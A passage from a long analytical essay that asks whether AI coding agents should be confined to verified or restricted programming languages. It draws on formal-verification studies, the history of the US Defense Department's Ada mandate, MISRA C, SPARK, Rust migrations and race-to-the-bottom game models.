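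The table shows how many proofs still worked after each kind of change. The human proofs came with the benchmark, and the three models were small and specialised in Lean proofs.

| Change to the code | Human proofs | Model proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Give the result a name before returning it | 100% | 100% |
| Move the whole body into a helper | 2% | 10–25% |
| Move one branch of a conditional into a helper | 18% | 20–25% |
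| Swap two operands, such as `a + b` | 18% | 55–61% |
| Reverse a conditional | 67% | 88–100% |

When Mandiga and Li combined the two changes that create helpers, 4.3% of the human proofs and 13.3% to 26.8% of the models' proofs still worked. But adding just the helper's name to one existing line fixed 109 of the 139 failures on which they tried it.

Small changes therefore often break proofs, but usually for trivial reasons, and an agent could repair the proofs with little effort. How much work larger changes would take remains unknown. The human proofs covered only 46 simple programs, typically one line long, and the study did not include new algorithms or new ways of storing data, which could require entirely new invariants and lemmas.

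Changes to the specification may matter more. In *How to solve secure program synthesis*, von Hippel, Henniger and colleagues (2026) point out that developers revise their requirements all the time and would want an updated proof after every revision. Waiting the six hours Claude needed for the compressor would be intolerable in that kind of work. Djinnlang's creators, who include Henniger, therefore recommend their language for software that people write once and rely on for a long time.

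If the agent finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the developer can't tell whether the specification is impossible to meet, the proof is very hard, or the model is too weak. This did not happen with any of the four Djinnlang programs, but it would be a serious problem for a company that let its agents release only verified code.

### Software without a precise specification

Even an agent that never fails at a proof cannot write programs in Djinnlang in which several threads share data, because the language does not support them. The result of such a program can depend on which thread runs first, so its specification would have to describe the permitted orders of events. Nobody has yet worked out how to reconcile such a specification with the rule that every input has only one acceptable output.

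Other verifiers can handle multithreaded code, including VeriFast, which checks C, Java and some Rust. Fan and colleagues used it to test models on 303 C functions, 45 of them concurrent. VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the code produced by older models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the failures they examined, 94% of the errors came from poor knowledge of this type of verifier and only a few from faulty reasoning, so better training would probably help.

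Timing is a harder problem. An encryption program can always return the right answer but take slightly longer for some keys, and an attacker who measures the delay may be able to work out the key. Djinnlang does not constrain how fast the model's code runs, so its guarantee does not cover such leaks. An untrusted model could also write a program that runs extremely slowly on certain inputs, which an attacker could use to overload it. Djinnlang's creators plan to let authors limit how many steps a program may take, but they expect the language to remain unsuitable for the most timing-sensitive cryptography.

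Much ordinary software has no precise specification. *Specifications Don't Exist*, a 2025 essay from Galois, a company that does verification for clients, argues that successful verification projects have concentrated on a small and unusual group of programs, such as compilers, cryptographic libraries and the cores of operating systems. People broadly agree on what these programs should do and can state it in simple mathematics.

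A formal specification can be hard to write for a format like PDF. PDF has an official standard, but many real files break it, and every PDF reader tries to repair them in its own way. Galois found that most files in a large collection were neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid. After several years of work, Galois's formal specification matched neither what existing readers do nor any agreed view of what they should do.

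An agent that must write verified code could prove limited properties of a program, for example that a PDF reader never writes outside its own memory. People may then wrongly trust the whole program. Von Hippel and colleagues give the example of libcrux, a verified cryptographic library. A review found serious vulnerabilities in it that its proofs did not cover.

### Whether models can write the specifications

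Galois argues that, given a good specification, verification is "not difficult, merely expensive", and that AI is now removing the expense. Writing the specification then becomes the bottleneck. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) also identifies the effort of writing specifications as the main limit on practical verification, and adds that even experts can overlook subtle errors in them.

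Models can draft specifications for people to review, as Djinnlang's creators had them do for their three small programs. Failed proofs can help with the review. While the compiler's specification was still being drafted, four proof obligations turned out to be impossible to meet, and each exposed a real mistake.

However, models do not yet draft specifications reliably. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that models given a task description and faulty code often wrote weak specifications, or ones that reflected the code instead of the description. Better prompts did not fully solve the problem. If an agent writes code first and specifies it afterwards, the specification may therefore repeat the code's mistakes.

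Weak specifications are also the hardest for reviewers to notice, because every line in them may be true. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026), Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B inserted conditions into correct programs. It scored 0.63 out of 1 for writing conditions that held when the program ran, but only 0.26 for writing ones that could detect deliberately introduced bugs. The model is old, and current ones are surely better.

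Progress in writing specifications may still be slower than it has been for proofs. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) explains that once a specification captures what the user wants, a proof checker can check the code and proofs automatically. Developers can therefore train models on huge numbers of proofs, but no program can check whether a specification matches someone's intentions.

The reply seems right for software whose users know what they want and can recognise a wrong statement of it, but it helps less when they have not decided. Galois describes asking clients whether a specification should allow some behaviour and hearing that they had never thought about the situation. A model could usefully find such questions and put them to people, and von Hippel and colleagues propose tools that show users different behaviours and let them mark which are acceptable, but in both cases a person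 still has to decide.

### What agents achieve when the statement is settled

In mathematics, agents can complete very large proofs when people have already agreed on what to prove. Dozens of Claude agents began a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in early August 2026 and completed it in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that they proved about 30,300 theorems and wrote six billion tokens in the process. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

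Earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that maps how theorems depend on one another. It stores statements separately from proofs and describes each theorem in plain language, so agents can find and reuse one another's work. The same methods could help with large verified programs.

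In October, the company Axiom released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines and resolving 34 noteworthy problems in the published argument.

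Even checking proofs of this size takes a lot of computing power. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was too big to check on the blogger's computer. Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

In March 2026, before either project, von Hippel and colleagues doubted that success in mathematics would carry over to software, partly because software proofs involve so much material. The two projects weaken that objection, since agents have now managed millions of lines of connected proofs. The researchers' other objections still hold. A mathematical theorem usually has a short statement built on standard definitions, and it only needs to be proved once. A statement about a program has to describe that particular program, usually with new definitions,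 and it changes when the program does.

Fermat's Last Theorem is close to ideal in this respect. Its statement fits on one line, and Anthropic used a tool to confirm that it matched the version in Lean's main library. The classification is less clear-cut because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups carefully.

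Mathematicians have a safeguard that software developers usually lack. If someone states Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean and forgets to exclude zero, the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no agent can prove it. For the same reason, Xena considers Axiom's success in proving the classification to be by far the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly. A mistaken software specification often gives no such warning, because an agent can write a program that satisfies it and prove that the program does so.

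## What became of earlier language mandates

Governments and companies have required human programmers to use restricted languages before. A *language mandate* is a rule by a government, customer or company that software be written in a given language or subset. The history of these mandates is some evidence about which restrictions last once people have to pay for them. The best-documented case is the US Defense Department's requirement to use Ada, which lasted from 1983 to 1997.

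### The Ada mandate

In the early 1970s each of the US armed services had its own programming languages. Nobody made a full count, but a common estimate was at least 450 languages and dialects. Often only the company that had written a system could maintain it. According to the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a review requested by the Department of Defense, the total cost of the department's computer systems rose 51% from 1968 to 1973, even though hardware was getting much cheaper.

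The department wanted a single language for *embedded* systems, the computers built into weapons and other equipment. No existing language met its requirements, so it held a design competition. In 1979 it chose the entry from Jean Ichbiah's team at Cii-Honeywell Bull and named the language Ada. Ada's compiler enforces strict distinctions between types. A running Ada program also raises an error if it tries to read past the end of an array, whereas a C program may continue with whatever data is there.

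In 1983 the US Department of Defense ordered its projects to use Ada for all new mission-critical software, and in 1987 it extended the rule to most of its other software. A project could get a waiver to use another approved language only if it showed that the language would cost less over the software's lifetime. Commercial products were exempt.

The Defense Department did not check whether the policy was worth its cost. GAO's *Status, Costs, and Issues Associated With Defense's Implementation of Ada* (1989), a report by congressional auditors, identified about $390 million of spending on Ada and related software engineering programmes. It found that the department had not shown that Ada saved money and could not provide a complete list of the projects using it.

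According to GAO's *Defense Policies and Plans for Implementing Ada* (1991), congressional committees believed the savings were late because too many projects still used other languages. In November 1990 Congress therefore put the requirement into law. Section 8092 of *Public Law 101-511* (1990) required Ada for all of the department's software after June 1, 1991, but only "where cost effective" and where no designated official had granted an exemption. The one-sentence section sets no penalty and does not define cost-effectiveness. In response, the Navy, which had required Ada only in weapons, extended its rule to information systems. The services still disagreed about how much code in other languages a project could include before it needed a waiver.

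Few projects asked for a waiver, and the services granted only 31 between 1992 and the National Research Council's review. In 1994, Ada made up just 33% of the mission-critical code written in high-level general-purpose languages, while C, which was never on the approved list, made up 22%. Some of this code was exempt or older than the mandate, so the figures probably understate compliance among new projects. But 31 waivers can't account for so much code in other languages, and the council concluded that many projects had ignored or manipulated the waiver rules. No Pentagon official had cracked down on them, according to Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996).

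The rule also led some people who obeyed it to make bad decisions. Some managers used Ada where it was a poor choice because they feared that asking for a waiver would reflect badly on them. Others gave up good tools for building graphical interfaces because the tools did not produce Ada code. The officials in charge approved most of the waiver requests they received, but they would have lacked the expertise to judge every waiver request if all projects had complied.

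The council's committee recommended keeping the requirement for warfighting software, such as weapon control and electronic warfare, and dropping it for everything else. It also advised the department to spend about $15 million a year to support Ada or abandon the requirement entirely. At the time, the department was planning to cut its support to almost nothing.

Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary who had requested the review, ended the requirement even for weapons. In *Use of the Ada Programming Language*, Paige (1997) told projects to choose a language on engineering grounds, considering lifetime cost, risk and the need to work with other systems. They still had to consider Ada but no longer needed a waiver to use another language. A year later the department decided to close the office that had promoted Ada since 1980, as Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office*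 (1998) reported.

### Why the Ada mandate ended

The obvious explanation is that writing in Ada cost too much, but the evidence does not support it for weapons. The National Research Council collected these comparisons with C:

| Type of software | Cost per line, Ada | Cost per line, C | Defects per 1,000 lines, Ada | Defects per 1,000 lines, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers and tools | $6.60 | $10.50 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
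| Military information systems | $30 | $25 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Embedded weapon systems | $150 | $175 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The figures for compilers and tools come from a project with more than a million lines in each language. Ada needed about 16% more lines for the same feature. After a correction for this, C still cost 1.37 times as much as Ada and had 5.9 times as many defects. The other two rows use proprietary data that outsiders could not check, and the committee included representatives of two companies that sold Ada products. Boeing, which used both languages on its 777 airliner, found no correlation between a system's language and its number of problems. Ada's advantage is therefore uncertain, but nothing here suggests that Ada made weapons software more expensive to write.

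Many of Ada's disadvantages came from poor compilers and limited use rather than from the language itself. Production-quality compilers took several years to appear after 1980, and the early ones were large, slow, unreliable and expensive. Ada was often the last language to get a compiler for a new processor. Fewer than 5% of professional programmers in the United States worked in Ada. In a sample of newspaper job advertisements, fewer than 3% of the references to languages and tools were to Ada, compared with more than 23% each for C and C++. Programmers had good reason to avoid a language that could tie them to the defence industry, and only 6 of the 53 leading computer science programmes taught it.

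These problems slowed Ada's early spread, but they were easing by the time the requirement ended. By then, Ada compilers were about as good as those for similar languages, one of them was free, and more colleges were teaching the language.

The growth of commercial software explains more of the Ada mandate's decline. When the Defense Department commissioned Ada, it was a dominant customer and had most of its software written to order. By the 1990s it could buy databases, networking software and graphical interfaces, which usually came with ready-made connections for C programs. Connections for Ada often arrived months or years later, cost more and needed updating whenever the product changed. For payroll or logistics, these drawbacks outweighed any advantage of the language.

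It can't explain why Paige dropped the rule for weapons, where commercial products were few and the committee had found that Ada gave the department an advantage. Resentment may have been part of the reason. An e-mail attributed to Paige in the newsgroup post *(unverified) Ada mandate cancelled (Greg A would be proud)* describes the requirement for warfighting systems as "the lone contentious point of resentment" in the department's software process. An executive at Rational, one of the two largest sellers of Ada compilers, told the trade journalist Keller that the change might even help Ada, since many engineers were hostile to it for being compulsory.

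The Ada mandate is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems for the idea that cost pressure ends language restrictions. The department never consistently enforced the mandate or measured its benefits, which left it vulnerable to complaints.

### Subsets that customers and certifiers demand

Boeing, which buys the software for its airliners from suppliers, had more success. In 1985 it began a programme to choose a common language, consulting several of the suppliers. They chose Ada, then spent years evaluating compilers, training staff and sharing experience. Boeing also wrote guidelines for a subset of Ada to use in safety-critical systems. On the 777, Ada accounted for 60% of the systems and 70% of the lines of code. Despite this preparation, Boeing concluded that it had underestimated how much retraining was needed.

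Car makers kept the language their suppliers already used. MISRA C, which a British motor-industry group first published in 1998, is a set of rules that forbid or discourage the riskier features of C. One of them bans requesting memory while the program is running:

```c
/* breaks a rule: the request can fail at any moment */
int *readings = malloc(n * sizeof(int));

/* follows it: the compiler reserves the space in advance */
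static int readings[64];
```

A brake controller that requests memory while the car is being driven might not get it. The version that follows the rule is guaranteed space for its readings, but only for 64 of them.

Programmers who follow MISRA C keep their compilers and most of their libraries. They need a checking tool and must rewrite or justify any code that breaks the rules. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, strongly recommends using a language subset, and car makers commonly require MISRA C from their suppliers. A supplier that ignored the rules could lose business, while Pentagon projects ran little such risk when they ignored Ada.

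MISRA C lasted partly because it allows exceptions. A project may never break a *mandatory* rule, but it may break a *required* one, such as the ban on requesting memory, if it records a *deviation* that explains the reason and why the code is still safe. Breaking an *advisory* rule doesn't require a formal deviation. Some exceptions are necessary because code that controls hardware sometimes has to do things the rules forbid. But a product with hundreds of approved deviations can still comply with the standard, so a rule can lose much of its force without being repealed, and a buyer learns little from a claim of compliance without reading the deviations.

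SPARK is much stricter. This subset of Ada leaves out features that make programs hard to analyse and adds contracts like those in Dafny. Its tools can prove that a program never divides by zero or reads outside an array and, if the contracts are detailed enough, that it gives the right results. Developers have used SPARK in military aircraft such as the Eurofighter Typhoon and in British air traffic control. They can exclude parts of a program from SPARK, but its tools then prove nothing about those parts.

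Writing contracts and finding proofs takes skilled work. But aviation authorities already demand expensive evidence that critical software is safe, and current certification rules let proofs replace some of the tests. A company that gave up SPARK would have to produce that evidence another way. This probably explains why SPARK has survived for decades in a small market that pays for certification and has spread little beyond that market.

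### The move to memory-safe languages

Governments have recently taken up programming languages again, mostly by giving advice. Since 2022 US security agencies have urged companies to move to *memory-safe* languages, which prevent errors such as reading outside an array or using memory after releasing it, because attackers often exploit these errors. Python, Java, Go and Rust are memory-safe except when programmers use features that bypass the protections, while C and C++ are not memory-safe.

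In October 2024 the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI added a deadline to this advice, asking makers of existing products written in unsafe languages to publish a memory safety plan by January 1, 2026. They set no deadline for replacing code, and products whose support would end before 2030 did not need a plan. The guidance was voluntary and set no penalty for missing the date, so in this respect it was even weaker than the Ada mandate.

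Google itself chose to begin moving Android development to Rust. Its developers use Rust as an alternative to C and C++ for new low-level code and leave much of the old code in place. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that in the first three quarters of 2025 Google's own developers added slightly more Rust than C++ to Android, after subtracting the lines they deleted. Memory errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time.

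Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. It estimates the historical rate for C and C++ at about 1,000 per million. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even though the Rust rate is based on a single case. If the number of cases follows a Poisson distribution, the upper end of the 95% interval is 5.6 cases, or 1.1 per million lines, which is still about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. A more serious problem with the comparison is that most of the Rust is newer, so people have had less time to find its errors.

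Rust also seemed to make development faster. For changes of similar size, developers made about 20% fewer revisions in Rust than in C++, and reviews took about 25% less time. Google's developers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes. These savings give developers a reason to keep using Rust without a mandate.

These figures do not show how much of the saving comes from Rust itself, because Google did not assign languages to tasks at random. Teams may have chosen Rust for new, self-contained components and kept C++ for changes to old, tangled code, which would make Rust look better even if it had no effect. Vander Stoep limited the comparison to Google's Android developers, many of whom write both languages. This reduces the effect of differences in skill, but not in tasks. The comparison with C++ also has little bearing on agents that would otherwise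 write Python.

Android also allows exceptions to Rust's rules, but only in blocks marked `unsafe`, which contain about 4% of its Rust code. The one potential vulnerability was in such code. Google caught it before release, and a separate protection in Android's memory allocator would have made it impossible to exploit. Vander Stoep argues that banning `unsafe` blocks would be unworkable because an operating system has to communicate with hardware and with code in other languages. Google instead gives the blocks extra review and plans to train its developers to write them.

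### Agents that translate old code into Rust

Rewriting a large working program by hand used to be too expensive for most companies, so Google left much of its C and C++ in place. AI agents have made rewriting far cheaper. The largest case of 2026 is Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser. It was written in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, as estimating that a small team would need a full year to rewrite its 535,496 lines. Bun's team had therefore planned to stay with Zig and reduce errors through style rules.

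Claude agents rewrote Bun in Rust, producing a million lines of code in under two weeks. Anthropic (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices, not counting staff time. The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests before release. Users and developers later found 19 faults introduced by the rewrite, and the team has fixed them all. In one test of 2,000 repeated builds, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Anthropic sells the model, so it has an interest in the result. It also bought Bun in December 2025 and employs the team, as Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*.

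Bun was an unusually good candidate. Its tests were in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against both versions, and they contained about a million checks, according to extracts from Sumner's post in Willison (2026). Before the main translation, Sumner and Claude wrote a rulebook for turning Zig into Rust and tried it on a few files. Other agents then reviewed each translated file. When they kept finding the same mistake, a rule was added and the affected files were regenerated.

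About 4% of Bun's new Rust code is in `unsafe` blocks, mostly where it calls C or C++. This is a reasonable compromise, but it means Rust's rules don't cover the whole program. Rust's compiler also doesn't check whether a translation behaves like the original. The blogger vjeux asked Claude to translate a Pokémon simulator line by line, and the resulting thousands of lines of Rust compiled. But Claude had simplified the complicated functions and defined a Pokémon's move differently in two files, so the parts did not work together.

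Some developers keep closer control. In February 2026 Andreas Kling used Claude Code and Codex to translate parts of the JavaScript engine in Ladybird, a new web browser, into Rust. Willison (2026), in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, quotes Kling explaining that a person decided what to translate. Kling started with fairly self-contained parts that had extensive tests.

Agents can move code out of Rust just as readily. In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) used a language model to translate the coding agent Codex CLI from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python. The two versions had similar benchmark scores. After the Bun rewrite, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto called Rust "expendable" in a remark reposted by Willison (2026), and said that projects used to be locked into their programming languages but increasingly are not.

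### Where the comparison with agents fails

Some of the obstacles that held Ada back hardly apply to agents. The Defense Department had to persuade people to learn a language that might harm their careers, and Boeing found retraining harder than it had expected. A company that uses agents doesn't have that workforce to retrain. Someone still has to train the model, but one round of training serves every copy. The best models also already write Rust about as successfully as Python on small tasks.

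A language rule can also be enforced much more strictly on AI agents than the Ada mandate was. The department relied on managers to report their own exceptions, and many did not. An agent cannot make an unreported exception if its harness runs only programs in the required language and the agent cannot change the harness. The company that runs the harness can still grant exceptions or switch the rule off, so exceptions could undermine the rule as they did the Ada mandate.

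Commercial software still puts pressure on language mandates, because an agent limited to capture-checked Scala or Dafny needs libraries and services built for other languages, just as Ada programmers did in the 1990s. Agents can easily write and maintain connections to this software, but the restricted language's guarantees don't cover the unchecked code on the other side. If companies add connections wherever convenient, they could end up like a car maker with hundreds of deviations, following the rule on paper while doing much of the work outside it.

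Cheap translation makes a language restriction easier both to adopt and to abandon. In 1997 the Defense Department had 50 million lines of Ada in its weapons, and the National Research Council saw no quick or cheap way to translate most of it. At Bun's price per line of original code, agents could translate that much for about $15 million, the amount the council's committee wanted to spend on supporting Ada every year. Testing and certifying the new weapons software would cost far more, but most companies have no such requirement. A large body of existing code therefore does much less to keep a restricted language in use than it did for Ada.

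## Will competition drive language restrictions out?

Agents can now move a large program from one language to another in weeks, so little except a company's own interest keeps its software in a restricted language. The argument that competition will drive such restrictions out has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A language restriction costs the company that adopts it something.
2. Rivals without the restriction gain from that cost.
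3. Much of the safety benefit goes to people outside the company.
4. No rule, customer or legal liability makes up the difference.
5. Companies that adopt the restriction therefore drop it.

The argument works only if the disadvantages of a restricted language outweigh all its benefits to the company. Companies accept plenty of small disadvantages that their rivals avoid, so all four premises could be true and the conclusion still false.

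### The adopter's inequality

A company that cares only about profit will keep a restriction if

C ≤ L + R + P

Each term is an amount of money per year:

- C is the cost of the restriction, such as extra spending on models, lost sales and work that the agent can no longer do.
- L is the company's own losses that the restriction prevents.
- R is the extra revenue from customers who pay for the assurance.
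- P is the expected penalty for dropping the restriction, which is the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size.

Losses that the restriction prevents for other people count only if they reach the company through R or P. L should also leave out any loss that a cheaper safeguard, such as a sandbox, would prevent, because a company can drop the restriction and keep the safeguard. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats the profit-only company as a kind of worst case, since the people who run and finance companies also care about the harm those companies do.

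All the figures in this table are invented:

| $ million per year | Coding assistant | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Extra model use | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Lost sales, or work passed to staff | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Writing and reviewing interfaces | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total cost, C | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Own losses avoided, L | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Revenue from assurance, R | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Expected penalty, P | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total return, L + R + P | 1.5 | 1.6 |

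The coding assistant's maker spends $10 million a year on models. Requiring the assistant to write Rust raises that spending by 40% and drives away customers who want Python. In total, the rule costs the maker $7 million and brings back only $1.5 million, so the maker drops it. It would do so even if the rule also saved its customers $8 million in failures and break-ins, which is more than the rule costs, because the maker wouldn't receive those savings.

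The payment agent belongs to a bank and handles 2 million payments a year. The restriction stops it from making 1% of them, so staff make those 20,000 payments by hand at $15 each. Without the restriction, 20 payments a year would go wrong, at an average loss of $50,000 each. The restriction prevents 16 of these. The bank also faces a 2% chance of a $30 million fine if it removes the restriction. It keeps the restriction because doing so leaves it $0.6 million better off.

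That result depends heavily on how strict the policy is. Each 1% of payments that staff have to make costs $0.3 million, so the restriction costs more than it saves once they make more than 3%. A policy that blocked 25% of payments, about the size of the loss in the Haskell tests under attack, would cost the bank $7.5 million in staff time alone.

### Costs, rivals and outsiders

Most measurements support the first premise. Capable agents spent 1.1 to 1.6 times as much in Rust as in Python on small tasks, proofs probably multiply the cost by ten or more, and strict limits on effects made agents fail at many tasks they could otherwise do. But Google's Android developers worked faster in Rust than in C++, and agents writing capture-checked Scala did about as well as agents using tool calls. The premise is therefore well supported for proofs and strict limits on effects, but doubtful for milder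 restrictions.

Whether a language restriction helps a company's rivals depends on which of its effects customers notice. If one agent completes three-quarters of its tasks and another completes half, most customers will choose the first. They are less likely to switch over the 16-cent difference between Rust and Python in Endoh's experiment. Delay can matter more than price. According to Askell and colleagues, a company that is first to market can lock in customers, keep its methods secret, and secure scarce data, hardware and staff. They also acknowledge that latecomers often do better, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

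The third premise has good support in ordinary software. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, describes bugs as a negative externality, meaning that users bear the cost rather than the developer. Some harm reaches people who never chose the product. Askell and colleagues cite a recall of over 8,000 Volkswagens for a possible brake fault that put pedestrians as well as drivers at risk. A very large accident could also cost more than the company responsible could pay, so even perfect liability law would not fully compensate the victims.

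However, an agent often works with its operator's files and money. If a bank's agent sends a payment to a thief, the bank may have to cover the loss. The premise is therefore much stronger for a company that sells agents than for one that runs them. A bank may insist on a restriction that its supplier would not have chosen.

### Rules, customers and liability

No law, technical standard or insurer's rule from 2026 appears to require AI agents to write in a checked language. The nearest laws apply to AI developers and don't regulate programming languages. Anthropic (2026) points to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act, which require developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

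The US agencies' advice on memory safety does concern languages, but it is voluntary and applies to software makers rather than agents. However, according to *New US Software Security Standards Target Critical Infrastructure Protection* in Today's General Counsel, the agencies' report suggests that failing to modernise insecure code may soon count as negligence. A company whose agents wrote new C code in 2027 might then struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care.

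Customers could demand language restrictions, as car makers do when they require MISRA C, but they usually cannot tell how safe a product is. Askell and colleagues compare an AI system to aviation software, which passengers cannot judge, and note that developers and regulators may not understand a complex model well enough to judge its safety either.

Checked languages partly solve this problem. A buyer can rerun the checker and get the same answer without trusting the seller, but can't check a promise that a model is well trained this way. The buyer still needs to read the specification and to know that every action went through the checker. An outside auditor with access to the harness could confirm the second point, and an insurer could offer a lower premium to companies that passed the audit.

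Some proposals would make the check narrow enough for a business to use soon. In his talk *Return of the Theorem*, the language designer Erik Meijer (2026) argues that an agent should have to prove each action safe before taking it. The agent would submit its plan in a simple logical form, and an SMT solver would check the plan against the company's written business rules. A bank could use this to enforce payment limits without requiring proofs about the rest of its software.

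The fourth premise is therefore mostly true at the end of 2026, but it describes current policy, which can change. National rules might also have limited reach, because AI companies can move to another country relatively easily.

### A race between developers

The usual mathematical version of the argument from competition comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

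c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, which is worth 1 to the winner. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things happen:

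- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so it gains εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and now it has an extra chance ε of causing a disaster when it does. This costs it ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = μ/(en), or s = 1 if μ is at least en

With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and μ = 1, s is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the probability of disaster rises to 80%. If the five teams are less hostile (e = 0.5), it falls to 60%.

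Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, the probability of disaster is 50% when no team knows any team's capability, and 67% when each team knows only its own or every team knows everyone's. A team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take risks. AI companies know each other's capabilities, since they publish benchmark scores with every new model.

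For restricted languages, the most useful part of the model is μ, the range of ability between teams divided by what a team can gain by dropping every precaution. Suppose the teams' abilities range over 20 points on some test (an invented figure). If a language restriction lowers a team's score by 2 points, μ is 10, and even five bitter rivals keep the restriction in full (s = 1) because μ is greater than en, which is 5. If it lowers the score by 25 points, μ is 0.8 and s falls to 0.16. The model therefore predicts that even under competition, teams keep precautions that reduce their capability only a little.

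Several of its assumptions fit language restrictions badly. In the model, each team decides once and one team wins, while companies that sell agents share a market and can change their safeguards with every release. A disaster in the model hurts all teams equally, but an agent that deletes a customer's database mostly hurts the customer and the seller, and rivals may benefit. For most companies, losing a contract is also much less bad than causing a disaster, so e should be well below 1. The model also assumes that caution always slows a team down, which is doubtful for Rust.

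The fit is better for companies whose agents write the code for new AI models. A lead of a few months could be valuable to these companies, only a handful of them are close to the frontier, and a serious loss of control could harm everyone. Restrictions on these agents are probably the most important for safety and the most likely to be dropped because of competition.

### When cooperation is rational

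Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, accept that competition can reduce safety but treat it as a problem companies can often solve. They consider two companies that each either develop AI responsibly or do not. Applied to a language restriction, one company's yearly profits might look like this (in $ million, again invented):

| | Rival keeps the restriction | Rival drops it |
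|---|---|---|
| Company keeps it | a = 10 | b = 2 |
| Company drops it | c = 12 | d = 6 |

If p is the probability that the rival keeps the restriction, it is rational for the company to keep it when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

With these numbers, the company does better by dropping the restriction whatever its rival does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if the rival keeps the restriction, and 6 instead of 2 if the rival drops it. The same is true for the rival, so both drop the restriction and get 6, although both would have had 10 if they had kept it.

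Now suppose a company that drops the restriction loses $3 million in fines or cancelled contracts, which lowers c to 9 and d to 3. The company should then keep the restriction if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to keep it too. If the penalty is above $4 million, the company should keep the restriction whatever the rival does. A penalty can therefore work without covering the whole disadvantage of keeping the restriction alone, as long as each company is confident enough that the other will keep it too.

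Askell and colleagues use the inequality to derive five factors that favour cooperation. The first is trust, which raises p. The other four are large gains when everyone cooperates (higher a), small losses from cooperating alone (higher b), small gains from exploiting a cooperative rival (lower c), and large losses when nobody cooperates (lower d). Repeated interaction also favours cooperation, because a company that breaks an agreement can expect its rivals to respond in the next round.

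Checked languages are unusually well suited to building trust, because companies could let an auditor confirm that their harness runs only checked programs. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about who is ahead is dangerous, but trust depends instead on information about who is keeping to the agreement.

An agreement would probably need someone to enforce it. Askell and colleagues contrast two schemes in other American industries. The nuclear industry runs its own inspection body, which has an agreement with the federal regulator and is generally considered a success. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which lacks such backing, has a weaker reputation. They also argue that drug companies, which gain a lot by being early, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers make selling unsafe drugs expensive.

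### What AI companies gave up and what they kept

AI companies have already had to choose between safety measures and keeping up with rivals. None of these measures was a restricted language, but the choices give some idea of how the companies behave.

The clearest evidence for the argument from competition comes from Anthropic. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI). Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It explained that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An Anthropic executive told TIME that making such commitments alone made no sense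 "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. OpenAI had left itself similar flexibility a year earlier. It wrote in its safety framework that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (Fortune, 2025).

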